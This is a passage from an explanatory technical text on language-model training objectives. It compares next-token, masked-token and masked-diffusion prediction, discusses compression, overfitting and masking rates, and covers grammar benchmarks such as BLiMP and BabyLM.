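- "The capital of Australia is ___." The label is "Canberra". Grammar calls for a name and the topic suggests an Australian city, which might still leave Sydney at 0.6 and Canberra at 0.1. No rule leads from there to the answer. The model needs the particular link between this country and this city, and with it the loss can fall from 2.30 to 0.11.
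- "17 + 25 = ___." The label is "42". A model that has learnt only to expect a two-digit number gives each of the 90 candidates 1/90, for a loss of 4.50. It could store all 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers. But there are 8.1 billion sums of five-digit numbers, so for those it pays to learn a method of adding.

The same formula scores all three, and no training pair includes the name of the skill it requires. A skill's effect on the average loss depends on how often the skill is needed. If one label in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, perfect arithmetic would lower the average loss by only 0.000045 nats. A model can therefore learn a skill without a visible change in its loss curve.

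### Good prediction as good compression

According to a long-standing argument, a model can't predict text very well without capturing the structure behind it. The argument is based on an exact link between prediction and file compression.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used arithmetic coding to turn language models into compressors. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. In the four-word example, "floor" gets the stretch from 0 to 0.5 and "mat" the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8. If the token is "mat", the coder keeps that stretch and divides it again for the next token. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, and any number inside it identifies the text. To decompress, a program runs the same model and at each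 step picks the token whose stretch contains the number.

Narrower intervals take more binary digits to specify, about −log₂ of the width. This logarithm equals the total next-token loss in bits, so "mat" takes 1.74 bits. A model with a lower loss on a text can therefore store it in fewer bits, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes.

Delétang and colleagues compressed the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The program gzip reduced the file to 32.3% of its size, while Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.3%, or about 0.66 bits per byte, which is below Shannon's figure for English. However, the file contains repetitive formatting code, and Chinchilla may have memorised some of the text, because its training data included Wikipedia. Chinchilla also compressed patches of photographs, although it was trained mainly on text. It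 reduced them to 48.0% of their original size according to the paper's table, or 43.4% according to its abstract. Both figures beat the 58.5% achieved by PNG, a format designed for images. Small models trained only on Wikipedia made the photographs about twice as large. Large language models were still by far the best text compressors two years later, according to *Know Your Limits* (2025).

The idea that compression measures intelligence is older than these models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it through Matthew Mahoney's 1999 proposal to use text compression as an intelligence test and the prize Marcus Hutter set up in 2006 for compressing Wikipedia. Compression works only by exploiting regularities. Once a model has used up the easy ones, such as common words and stock phrases, it can save more bits only by finding others, like those the three blanks suggest.

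The 8.3% in the Wikipedia experiment leaves out the model itself. With Chinchilla's parameters included, the compressed file is 140 times the size of the original. But to judge whether a model could store its training text, its size should be compared with all of that text, which for Chinchilla was far larger than the one file. The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion parameters, or 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its 4 trillion training tokens come to around 16 terabytes at roughly four bytes each. Even at Chinchilla's compression rate, the text would be some twenty times larger than the model. The model can't store all of it, so much of the drop in loss must come from learning regularities in the text.

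The loss doesn't establish which regularities the model found. Finzi and colleagues describe a case in which a worse loss went with more useful learning. They trained models on chess games written either with the moves before the final board or with the board before the moves, which was harder to predict. After brief further training, both groups did equally well on chess puzzles, but the models trained on the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues think that working out the moves from the final board had forced these models to represent positions in more detail. The final loss measures how unpredictable the data remained, and two models can reach the same value after learning very different amounts.

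### How far surface statistics go

Sceptics reply that counting word sequences can also lower the loss considerably. A table of five-word sequences can fill the blank about Australia, because "capital of Australia is Canberra" is a common phrase. The table does worse on the sentence about letters from the bank, because if it has no entry for "letters from the bank were", it falls back on shorter sequences such as "the bank was". It also cannot work out a sum that never appeared in the text.

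Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how closely real models follow such statistics. They used more than 1,400 copies of models saved at different points in training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and used three kinds of network. The test words came from web sentences absent from the models' training text. For each copy, the researchers tried to predict the logarithm of the probability it gave to each word, using how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context.

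The three quantities explained the most variation early in training, between 86% and 98% depending on the model. The share then fell, but after the first steps of training it never dropped below half, even in the largest models. In every model, predictions first came to resemble plain word frequencies, then the statistics of two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences, the longest that Michaelov and colleagues tested.

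These figures support the sceptics less than they seem to. A perfect predictor would also give common phrases a high probability, because they are common, so a close match does not prove that the model works like a table. The match also fell most in the largest models, as they began to outscore smaller ones on standard tests. However, even late in training, the models still gave common words more probability than the five-word statistics justified.

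Surface statistics and deeper structure are therefore better seen as successive ways to lower the loss than as competing descriptions of what a model learns. Word frequencies come first because they are easy to learn and useful at every position. Once the model has learned them, any further reduction in loss has to come from something else.

### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar order in the skills models learn. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that pretraining produces skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations built from them, even though nobody arranged the text to teach them in that order.

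They wrote 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or "b" into "B", and 38 were composite, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested ten models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, using about twenty copies of each model saved during the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a model as having a skill from the first copy that got at least 80% of the answers exactly right.

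The models learned copying and simple pronoun questions first, then switching between capital and small letters, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. They learned multi-step arithmetic and most of the combinations late or never. Liu and colleagues compared the order in every pair of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, although the model families had trained on different mixes of text.

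The agreement depends on what counts as having a skill. When Liu and colleagues counted a skill from the point where a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53. They suspect that weak models meet this definition too easily. A model that never gets more than 10% right reaches half of its best at 5%, long before it can do the task. That is a reasonable defence, but accepting it limits the finding to the order in which tasks become feasible. Some tasks also had only 10 or 20 questions, so one or two lucky answers could change when a skill appeared. Tasks that a model never learnt tied for last place in its ranking, which may raise the agreement between models that failed at the same tasks.

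The claim about combinations had less support. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both, which shouldn't happen if the model builds the composite skill out of the simple ones. All three involved picking out a first letter.

For each task, Liu and colleagues also averaged the network's internal activity over the prompts it answered correctly, which gave one vector per task. Tasks with similar vectors tended to improve at similar times. From the vectors and the learning curves of the other tasks, they could predict the curve of a composite task they had left out, explaining between 68% and 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. The predictions were less accurate for every model when they used only the simple tasks. The curves of composite tasks thus have something in common that their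 parts don't account for and that a single average loss doesn't show.

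## Choosing between masked and next-token prediction

Both objectives use the cross-entropy loss, so the choice between them depends on their training pairs. These determine how much context each prediction has, how many labels a text supplies, and whether the trained model can generate text.

Masked-token prediction lets the model use context on both sides of a word. A next-token model computes the same vector for "bank" in "The bank was steep and muddy" and "The bank was closed on Sunday", because it uses only the words up to that point, which are the same in both sentences. A masked model also uses the later words, so the two vectors can differ. This helps with tasks where the whole text is available before the model starts, such as sorting reviews or matching documents to a search query.

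Next-token prediction gives a label for nearly every token, while BERT's masking rate gives about one for every seven. A model trained on next-token prediction can also generate text without any added procedure, by repeating the task it was trained on. A masked model has no equally obvious way to generate text, so someone has to append mask symbols to the prompt, decide how many to add, and choose an order for filling them.

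### Why separate guesses clash

The order matters because a masked model predicts each hidden token separately. Suppose the input is "She flew to ■ ■", and the only possible destinations are San Francisco and Los Angeles, which are equally likely. A perfectly trained model gives "San" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first position, and "Francisco" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second.

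| Result | True probability | Probability with separate guesses |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Los Angeles | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| San Angeles | 0 | 0.25 |
| Los Francisco | 0 | 0.25 |

If a program fills both positions at once, it produces a mixed name half the time. A next-token model avoids this because it predicts the second word with the first already in its context. It picks "San" with probability 0.5 and then gives "Francisco" a probability of 1. The two separate predictions each have a loss of 0.693 nats, or 1.386 in total, while the next-token model has a loss of 0.693 on the first word and 0 on the second.

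More training can't fix this, because each separate probability is already correct. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that multiplying exact probabilities for single tokens gives the wrong probability for the combination whenever the tokens depend on each other. In its example, the answer should be either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", but the most probable result of guessing each token separately is "Harry Wars".

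*Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) measures the error in an artificial setting where the true probabilities are known, so a badly trained model can't be the cause. The data consist of blocks of binary digits that almost always obey a parity rule, such as having an even number of ones. Sampling the digits separately produced blocks that broke the rule close to 50% of the time. Sampling whole blocks from their joint probabilities removed the error, but it required going through every possible block, which is impossible for sentences.

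### A controlled comparison

None of this matters much if the model only has to represent text, not write it. For years developers assumed that masked-token prediction was the right way to train such models. Then next-token models given some masked training afterwards began to lead the rankings for text representation. But they were much larger than typical masked models and had trained on more text, so it was unclear whether the training objective explained their lead.

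Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. Models of the same size had the same architecture, and all were trained on the same English web text in the same order. The default run used 100 billion tokens. The basic comparison used 15 of the models. At each size, one model was trained on next-token prediction and four on masked-token prediction, at masking rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%.

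The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them briefly on annotated tasks). They used twelve datasets, tried six learning rates (the size of the training steps) and five random seeds for each, and did over 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs. Every model could use context on both sides during fine-tuning, so the next-token models had at most 1,000 steps to learn to use the words to the right.

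| Task | Objective | 210M | 610M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Masked (40%) | 84.9 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| | Next-token | 82.8 | 83.6 | 82.7 |
| Question answering | Masked (40%) | 49.4 | 62.8 | 70.3 |
| | Next-token | 39.3 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| Retrieval | Masked (40%) | 75.8 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| | Next-token | 72.8 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Name tagging | Masked (40%) | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| | Next-token | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 |

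On average, masked training did clearly better than next-token training on classification and question answering, and better by a smaller margin on retrieval. Its advantage in classification came almost entirely from tasks that compare two texts. The billion-parameter models scored 84.4 with masked training and 71.9 with next-token training when judging whether one sentence follows from another, but 92.9 and 92.5 when judging the sentiment of film reviews.

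Much of the large gap in question answering comes from one dataset, ReCoRD, where the model has to fill a blank in a statement about a passage. The next-token models scored between 0.4 and 4.9 on it. The masked model with 610 million parameters scored 39.9, perhaps partly because the format resembles its pretraining. But masked training also produced higher scores on the other two datasets. On SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of the passage, the masked model of that size scored 77.8 and the next-token model scored 69.4.

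On name tagging, which means marking the people, places and organisations in a text, next-token training did as well as masked training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognising a name requires less of the surrounding text than the other tasks do. They also report that next-token training scored substantially higher at 610 million parameters, but that comparison is with a model trained at a 40% masking rate. The model trained at 20% scored 92.8, slightly above the next-token model's 92.7.

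### Early progress and two-stage training

Next-token models learned faster at first. The scores below are for models with 610 million parameters, saved during pretraining and then fine-tuned.

| Tokens seen | Classification, next-token | Classification, masked | Retrieval, next-token | Retrieval, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 73.6 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 30.6 |
| 12 billion | 78.6 | 72.5 | 65.2 | 54.5 |
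| 24 billion | 80.6 | 81.4 | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| 47 billion | 82.7 | 85.6 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| 95 billion | 83.5 | 86.4 | 76.1 | 79.3 |

The next-token models probably led early partly because they had more labels, since a masking rate of 40% supplies only 40 labels for every 100 tokens. They then levelled off while the masked models kept improving. The next-token models were also less sensitive to the learning rate during fine-tuning, so they need less trial and error.

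These results suggest starting with next-token prediction and switching to masked-token prediction later. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this at three training lengths, with several ways of dividing the steps between the two. Spending the first quarter of the steps on next-token prediction beat masked training alone in 11 of 12 comparisons (four kinds of task at three lengths). In the longest runs, it raised the classification score from 87.0 to 87.9 and the question-answering score from 62.8 to 67.8. An equal split gave less consistent results, and its question-answering score of 59.5 was below that of masked training alone.

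They also took models that had completed their 100 billion tokens and trained each on about 52 billion more with masking. The former next-token model rose from 42.1 to 66.6 on question answering, nearly matching the 67.7 of the model trained with masking throughout. It scored higher on classification (88.4 against 87.5) and slightly higher on retrieval and name tagging. Its original weakness therefore seems to have been a lack of practice with right-hand context, which a few tens of billions of tokens could largely fix. This helps anyone with a limited budget, because they can easily download a large next-token model instead of paying for the first stage of training.

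All of these models had at most a billion parameters and were trained only on English. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with different seeds but generally trained only one model for each pretraining setting, so differences of half a point could be due to chance in pretraining.

### How much to hide

BERT's 15% masking rate became a convention because researchers believed that hiding more would leave too little context to learn from. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that for models the size of the larger BERT, masking 40% gave better results than 15% on standard tests of language understanding and question answering. Even at 80%, models kept 95% of their performance after fine-tuning.

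Wettig and colleagues separated two opposing effects of raising the masking rate. A higher rate removes context, which makes each prediction harder, but it also adds labels, which makes training more effective. In a 1,000-token text, going from 15% to 40% cuts the visible context from 850 tokens to 600 and raises the number of labels from 150 to 400. Larger models did best at higher rates than smaller ones.

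The best masking rate also depends on how the program selects tokens to hide. Scattered single tokens are often easy to guess from their neighbours, such as "less" after "flight". Hiding whole runs of words, or words that usually occur together, removes these clues even at a low rate. Wettig and colleagues found that scattered masking needed a higher rate than these methods.

Three years later, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues confirmed that larger models tend to benefit from more masking, but found no single best rate. For retrieval, 50% gave the highest average score at all three model sizes. For question answering, the best rate was 20% for the two smaller models and 40% for the largest. Some results followed no obvious pattern. For example, the billion-parameter model scored 68.4 on question answering at 20%, 62.0 at 30% and 70.3 at 40%. Each rate had only one pretraining run, so the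 dip at 30% may be due to an unlucky run, although the 610-million-parameter model had a similar dip.

### Masked diffusion: every masking rate at once

A model trained only at a 15% masking rate is rarely trained to fill in nearly empty texts, which it would have to do to write from scratch. *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (Amador Díaz López, 2026) tested ordinary BERT at several masking rates. The model restored 61.0% of hidden tokens when 15% were masked, 37.5% at 45% and 24.4% at 60%. At very high rates it began to repeat itself.

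Masked diffusion language models train at all rates from none to all. The name comes from image generators that learn to turn noise into a picture step by step. For text, the noise is masking. For each training text, the program draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and scores the predictions for the hidden tokens. The loss is

L = ∫₀¹ E[ (1/t) Σᵢ −ln q(xᵢ | xᵗ) ] dt

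where xᵗ is the text after masking at rate t, the sum covers the hidden positions, and E is the average over random choices of which tokens to hide. A higher rate hides more tokens and so adds more terms to the sum. Dividing by t compensates for this, so that every rate counts equally. The whole expression is a weighted mixture of ordinary masked-token losses.

The mixture has a property that no single masking rate offers. Take a text that consists only of a city's name, again San Francisco or Los Angeles with equal probability. At rate t, the program hides both words with probability t², and the two predictions then cost 2 ln 2 in total. If it hides only one word, the other gives the answer away and the loss is zero. For a perfect model, the loss is therefore

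∫₀¹ (1/t) × t² × 2 ln 2 dt = ln 2

This is 0.693 nats, the same as the next-token loss for the whole name, whereas hiding both words every time would give a loss of 1.386. For a model with imperfect predictions, the formula gives an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the text's probability. Masked training can therefore produce a proper model of whole texts, as long as it includes every masking rate.

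To generate text with a masked model, a program places a row of mask symbols after the prompt. The model predicts all the hidden tokens, and the program keeps some of the predictions and runs the model again with those tokens as context. Amador Díaz López did this with BERT, keeping the most probable predictions and filling more positions in each pass as the context grew. With 20 masks and five passes, the schedule fills 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6 positions. If the program keeps "San" in one pass, the model can use it to predict "Francisco" in a later one. If the program fills both positions in the same pass, it can again combine parts of different names.

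One experiment tested whether a masked model needs diffusion training to generate text at all. Without further training, BERT answered 11.0% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a school science test, and 4.2% on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. Most of its outputs matched none of the answer options. Ordinary masked training on the tasks raised the scores to 28.2% and 24.6%. The write-up describes the result as a usable generator, but guessing among four options would give about 25%. RoBERTa-large, a masked model with better pretraining, reached 44.2% and 33.8%. On paraphrasing questions, the retrained BERT scored in the same range as a published BERT model with diffusion training, though the two models were trained differently and generated text differently.

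### How diffusion models compare with next-token models

The main attraction of diffusion models is speed. A next-token model needs one pass for each token, while a diffusion model can fill several positions per pass. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists three commercial systems, including Google's Gemini Diffusion, whose developers report speeds of thousands of tokens per second. But filling more positions per pass means guessing more tokens independently of each other, which *ParallelBench* (2025) describes as a fundamental trade-off between speed and quality. A common compromise is to generate the text in blocks from left to right, filling positions in parallel within each block.

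The best-known result on quality is for LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch. According to Li and colleagues, it performs comparably to Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. The comparison shows that masked diffusion can work at this size, but it does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the two models had different developers and training text. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that controlled comparisons remain scarce and that nearly all language models in commercial use still predict the next token.

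*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares next-token models with several kinds of diffusion model, at sizes up to 1.7 billion parameters. One kind corrupts text with random tokens instead of mask symbols. At the largest size, it had worse perplexity than the next-token and masked models but beat both on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Perplexity was a good guide to quality among models of the same kind but was misleading when used to compare different kinds. Training masked diffusion models with a plain cross-entropy loss took about 12% less computation for the same result.

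Some researchers thought next-token training might also be better for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. Most theories of in-context learning covered only next-token models. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, analysed both objectives together. In their setting, each task is a set of input–output examples. A next-token model predicts each output from the examples before it, and a masked model predicts it from all the other examples. As the numbers of tasks and examples grow, the upper limits that the researchers derived on the error shrink at the same rate for both objectives.

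Equal upper limits do not guarantee equal performance, and the theory is heavily simplified. It ignores the order of the examples and hides one output at a time instead of a random selection of tokens. Still, in experiments on learning mathematical functions from examples, a masked model performed comparably to a next-token model built like GPT-2. In-context learning therefore does not seem to depend on predicting from left to right, although experiments with number pairs are not enough to establish this for language.

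### Training repeatedly on the same text

The comparisons so far mostly assume plenty of new text. When text is scarce, developers have to train on it several times. Masking then has an advantage, because its training pairs change each time and the model can't simply memorise one label for each input.

In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) tested whether mixing the two objectives could combine fast learning with resistance to memorisation. They trained 50 models with 470 million parameters, each on 32 billion tokens, counting repeats. The training runs ranged from one pass over 32 billion different tokens to 128 passes over about 250 million.

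The combined loss is

L = α × L(next-token) + (1 − α) × L(masked diffusion)

where α runs from 0 (masked diffusion only) to 1 (next-token only). Both objectives trained the same network. For next-token prediction the input was the original text with a causal mask, and for masked diffusion it was the masked text with no causal mask. Samuel and Charpentier split each training step across 256 processors and gave every processor one of the two objectives, so α was also the share of the text that went to next-token prediction.

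They tested the models on nine sets of questions about grammar, common sense and school subjects, and rescaled the scores so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. The table gives the average scores when the models read from left to right.

| Passes over the text | Next-token only | Best mixture | α of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 63/64 |
| 32 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 3/4 |
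| 128 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 1/8 |

At 128 passes, the next-token model had overfitted badly. Its loss on the training text kept falling while its loss on new text rose. The mixture scored twice as high as the next-token model. Masked diffusion alone did not overfit, but it learned slowly. When scored with context on both sides, it reached 21.4 after 32 passes and 21.0 after 128, while the best mixtures reached 25.3 and 23.0.

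Samuel and Charpentier recommend setting α so that the next-token objective covers the text about 16 times. For 128 passes, this gives α = 16/128, or 1/8. In their experiments, more than 32 next-token passes led to overfitting, and fewer than 8 left the model undertrained. For 16 or fewer total passes, they recommend giving masked diffusion 1/64 of the training.

They conclude that a mixture is best in every setting. For a single pass, the evidence for this is weak if the model will only read from left to right. The mixture led by 0.8 points, but next-token training won on four of the nine tests, and the table shows the best of several mixtures. The mixture has a clearer advantage when the model can use context on both sides. One part in 64 was enough to beat pure masked diffusion when they scored the models that way. It also let the models process a prompt in both directions before answering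 from left to right, which added about a point without further training.

The training code behind the recommendation gave the next-token loss twice the weight it has in the formula above. The original formula also included this factor of two, to balance the 1/t in the masked-diffusion loss, but Samuel and Charpentier removed it in an erratum as mathematically incorrect and unnecessary. The reported number of passes for each objective is unchanged. Samuel and Charpentier expect the same balance to suit larger models, because earlier work found that overfitting from repetition does not depend on model size, but they did not test this.

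How many passes are safe also depends on the network's design. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, studied a failure that appeared while AI agents were searching for better designs for a small next-token model. The agents had added memory tables that store a separate vector for each pair or triple of consecutive tokens and feed it into the network. During the first pass over the text, the losses on training text and new text fell together. When the second pass began, the two curves split sharply, like a fork, and the gap widened again at the start of each later pass.

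Yu and colleagues reproduced this in a simple eight-layer model. Over 20 passes, the gap grew steadily with the tables and stayed much smaller without them. The gap was largest after rare sequences. If "lighthouse keeper" occurs once in the training text and the next word is "slept", every pass raises the probability of "slept" and lowers the probability of every other word. The loss on a new text in which the keeper "waved" therefore rises with each pass. In an ordinary network, training on similar contexts counteracts this by raising the probability of other continuations. Giving each sequence its own table entry weakens that effect.

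To test this explanation, they left a random 2% of three-token contexts out of the loss from the second pass onwards. In that pass, the gap for those contexts grew by 0.007 nats, compared with 1.018 when they were included. The gap for other contexts still grew by about 1.0, so almost all the damage to a context came from training on that same context.

More text reduced the problem. Yu and colleagues varied the training text from 6 million to 994 million tokens and made three passes over each version. With 994 million tokens, the gap was only 0.13 nats after the second pass and 0.22 after the third. But when they trained this model further on small collections, with five passes over each, the gap reached 0.68 nats on mathematics, 0.92 on computer code and 2.46 on more text of the original kind. Freezing the table at the start of this stage cut the gaps to between 0.16 and 0.34.

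The experiments used only next-token prediction, so they don't show whether masking would prevent the fork. They are compatible with Samuel and Charpentier's result, since an ordinary network trained for 20 passes without overfitting in one study and overfitted after more than 32 in the other. A developer who adds memory tables can't rely on either number.

### Which objective for which purpose

| Purpose | Objective |
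|---|---|
| Classifying or comparing texts, or finding answers in a passage | Masked-token prediction, ideally after a first stage of next-token prediction |
| Retrieval | The same two stages; masking rates near 50% worked best in masked-only training |
| Tagging names | Either |
| Writing text | Next-token prediction; masked diffusion if speed matters most |
| Many passes over scarce text | A mixture, with about 16 next-token passes |

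When data is scarce, the better objective can depend on how much computing time is available. A model trained for one pass over a few billion tokens learns faster with next-token prediction, which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest for languages with little written material. If there is enough computing time for a hundred passes over the same tokens, most of the training should use masking, because a model trained only on next-token prediction would overfit. If a next-token model already exists, training it further with masking usually takes less computing than either option, though the objective also affects how well a model recalls facts.

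## Testing what the model has learnt about grammar

Most of the scores in the comparison of objectives came from models that researchers had trained further on annotated tasks. Researchers can test grammar without further training, using only the probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to sentences.

The test starts from a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small respect, one grammatical and one not:

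- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

A program scores both sentences in a pair and counts the model as correct if the grammatical one scores higher. The result is the share of correct choices over many pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

For a next-token model, the score is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities:

score = Σᵢ ln q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

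This is the total next-token loss with its sign reversed. The table works through the example with invented probabilities.

| Words | Log-probability with "are" | Log-probability with "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −18.42 | −18.42 |
| are / is | −1.90 (probability 0.15) | −3.00 (probability 0.05) |
| on | −2.53 | −2.30 |
| the | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| table | −3.22 | −3.22 |
| Total | −26.76 | −27.63 |

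The opening words add the same amount to both totals, so the result depends on the verb and what follows it. "On" is slightly more probable after "is", but the difference at the verb outweighs this, and the grammatical sentence is about 2.4 times as probable. Some experiments compare only the probabilities of the two verbs. Others compare perplexity, which favours the same sentence as the totals do if both sentences have the same number of tokens.

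A masked model needs a different score because it doesn't predict from left to right. The program hides the first token, records the log-probability that the model gives to it, restores it, and moves on to the next:

score = Σᵢ ln q(xᵢ | all the other tokens)

The example has nine words, so this takes nine passes if each word is one token. A wrong verb can lower the score twice, once when the program hides the verb and again when it hides the subject. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.7 and "is" 0.2 when the verb is hidden. When "keys" is hidden, the model might give it a probability of 0.03 with "are" visible but only 0.01 with "is", because "is" suggests a singular subject. If the other seven words score the same in both sentences, the difference between the sentences' scores is ln(0.7/0.2) + ln(0.03/0.01), or 2.35.

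This score can rank two sentences even though it doesn't give their probabilities. Words split into several tokens, such as "flightless", score too high because each piece is easy to predict from the others. Hiding the later pieces of the word along with the one being scored reduces the problem.

### Why neighbouring words are not enough

A good score is only informative if the model couldn't get it from adjacent words. Take these two pairs:

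- The queen made up her mind. / The queen made up his mind.
- The king made up his mind. / The king made up her mind.

Suppose a model can use only the two previous words. At the pronoun, its context is "made up" in all four sentences, so it gives "her" the same probability after a queen as after a king. At "mind", its context is "up her" or "up his", which also leaves out the subject. The rest of each pair is identical. The model therefore favours the same pronoun in both pairs, getting one pair right and the other wrong. It fails on half of such cases, however much text it has trained on.

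A five-word window would be enough here, but not for "The queen, after a long talk with the ministers, made up her mind". Any number of words can separate the subject from the pronoun. The test must also include both pairs, because a model that always gives "her" the higher probability would be right on every sentence about a queen.

### Agreement experiments and BLiMP

Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg applied this reasoning to verbs in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). An LSTM is an older neural network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. The researchers gave it the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences and trained it to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong less than 1% of the time, but most of the sentences were easy because no noun like "cabinet" came between a plural subject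 and its verb. Errors increased when there were such nouns, and were much more common when the network had trained only on predicting the next word.

Later networks did better with next-word training alone. In *Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically* (2018), LSTMs trained this way usually gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in four languages. This held even in sentences that were grammatical but meaningless, where familiar word combinations are little help.

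*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, concluded that both masked and next-token transformers also consistently give grammatical tokens a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. After "The girl who had three dogs", for example, "plays" generally gets a higher probability than "play", though accuracy varies with the nouns and verbs. The models also handle rules other than subject-verb agreement, such as the rule that "any" usually needs an earlier negative word like "not", or that a verb can lack its object if an earlier "what" stands for it. Results improved with larger models and more training text.

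BLiMP, published in 2020, turned such tests into a standard benchmark. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs, generated from templates and covering 12 areas of grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) describe its human baseline in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*. Twenty paid evaluators each judged five pairs from every set. Individual evaluators chose the intended sentence close to 90% of the time, and their combined judgements reached 96%, so a model can score below 100% and still do as well as a person.

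### Training on as many words as a child hears

By the early 2020s, the more pressing question was how much text a model needs to learn grammar. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, while a 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026).

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The standard corpus for 2025 included 29 million words of child-directed speech, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Competitors could also use their own text.

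Bazin and colleagues collected BLiMP scores for models of this kind. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right.

| Model | Objective | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | Masked | 73 | 80 |
| ELC-BERT, a 2023 winner | Masked | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-2 design | Next-token | 66 | 75 |

The highest score at 100 million words was 86, from GPT-BERT, a 2024 winner that mixes the two objectives. A MiniBERTa trained on a million words scored 59. Increasing the text to 10 million words added 14 points, and increasing it to 100 million added another 7. Models can therefore learn much of what BLiMP tests from a realistic amount of text, though none of these models scored as high as an individual human evaluator.

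The masked models have the highest scores in the table, but they differ from the next-token model in more than their training objective. Charpentier and colleagues describe their GPT-2 as a naive baseline, whereas competition entrants designed ELC-BERT to learn as much as possible from little text.

The 2025 winners scored lower on BLiMP than earlier winners, with 71 at 10 million words and 77 at 100 million. This need not mean the methods got worse. From 2025 the rules limited training to about ten passes over the text, after the organisers found in 2024 that more passes improved results. The organisers also ranked models on a wider set of tests and rewrote the scoring program.

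Through 2025 all submissions were in English, as *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) notes, so the lessons may not apply to other languages. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a category for models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese. The workshop for that round is due at the end of October 2026.

### Constructions that models still fail

BLiMP mostly tests grammar that is common in ordinary text. Linguists are more interested in constructions that children master despite rarely hearing an example that shows which rule is correct. Noam Chomsky argued from this "poverty of the stimulus" that children must be born with constraints specific to language, because they arrive at the same grammar even though what they hear is compatible with many.

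*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 4,500 minimal pairs covering four such constructions. The pairs are made from words common in both child-directed text and Wikipedia.

- Questions: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is correct because English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. Moving the first one gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
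- Islands: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is grammatical, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not, because a question word can't stand for something inside the phrase "after seeing".
- Binding: in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the pronoun has to match the nearer noun.
- *Wanna*: "When do you wanna laugh?" is acceptable, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

The transformers use the GPT-2 design and were trained on up to 100 million words of speech transcripts, stories and simple articles. The last column shows the original GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

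| Construction | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M | Original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 67.9 | 78.9 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Questions | 55.0 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
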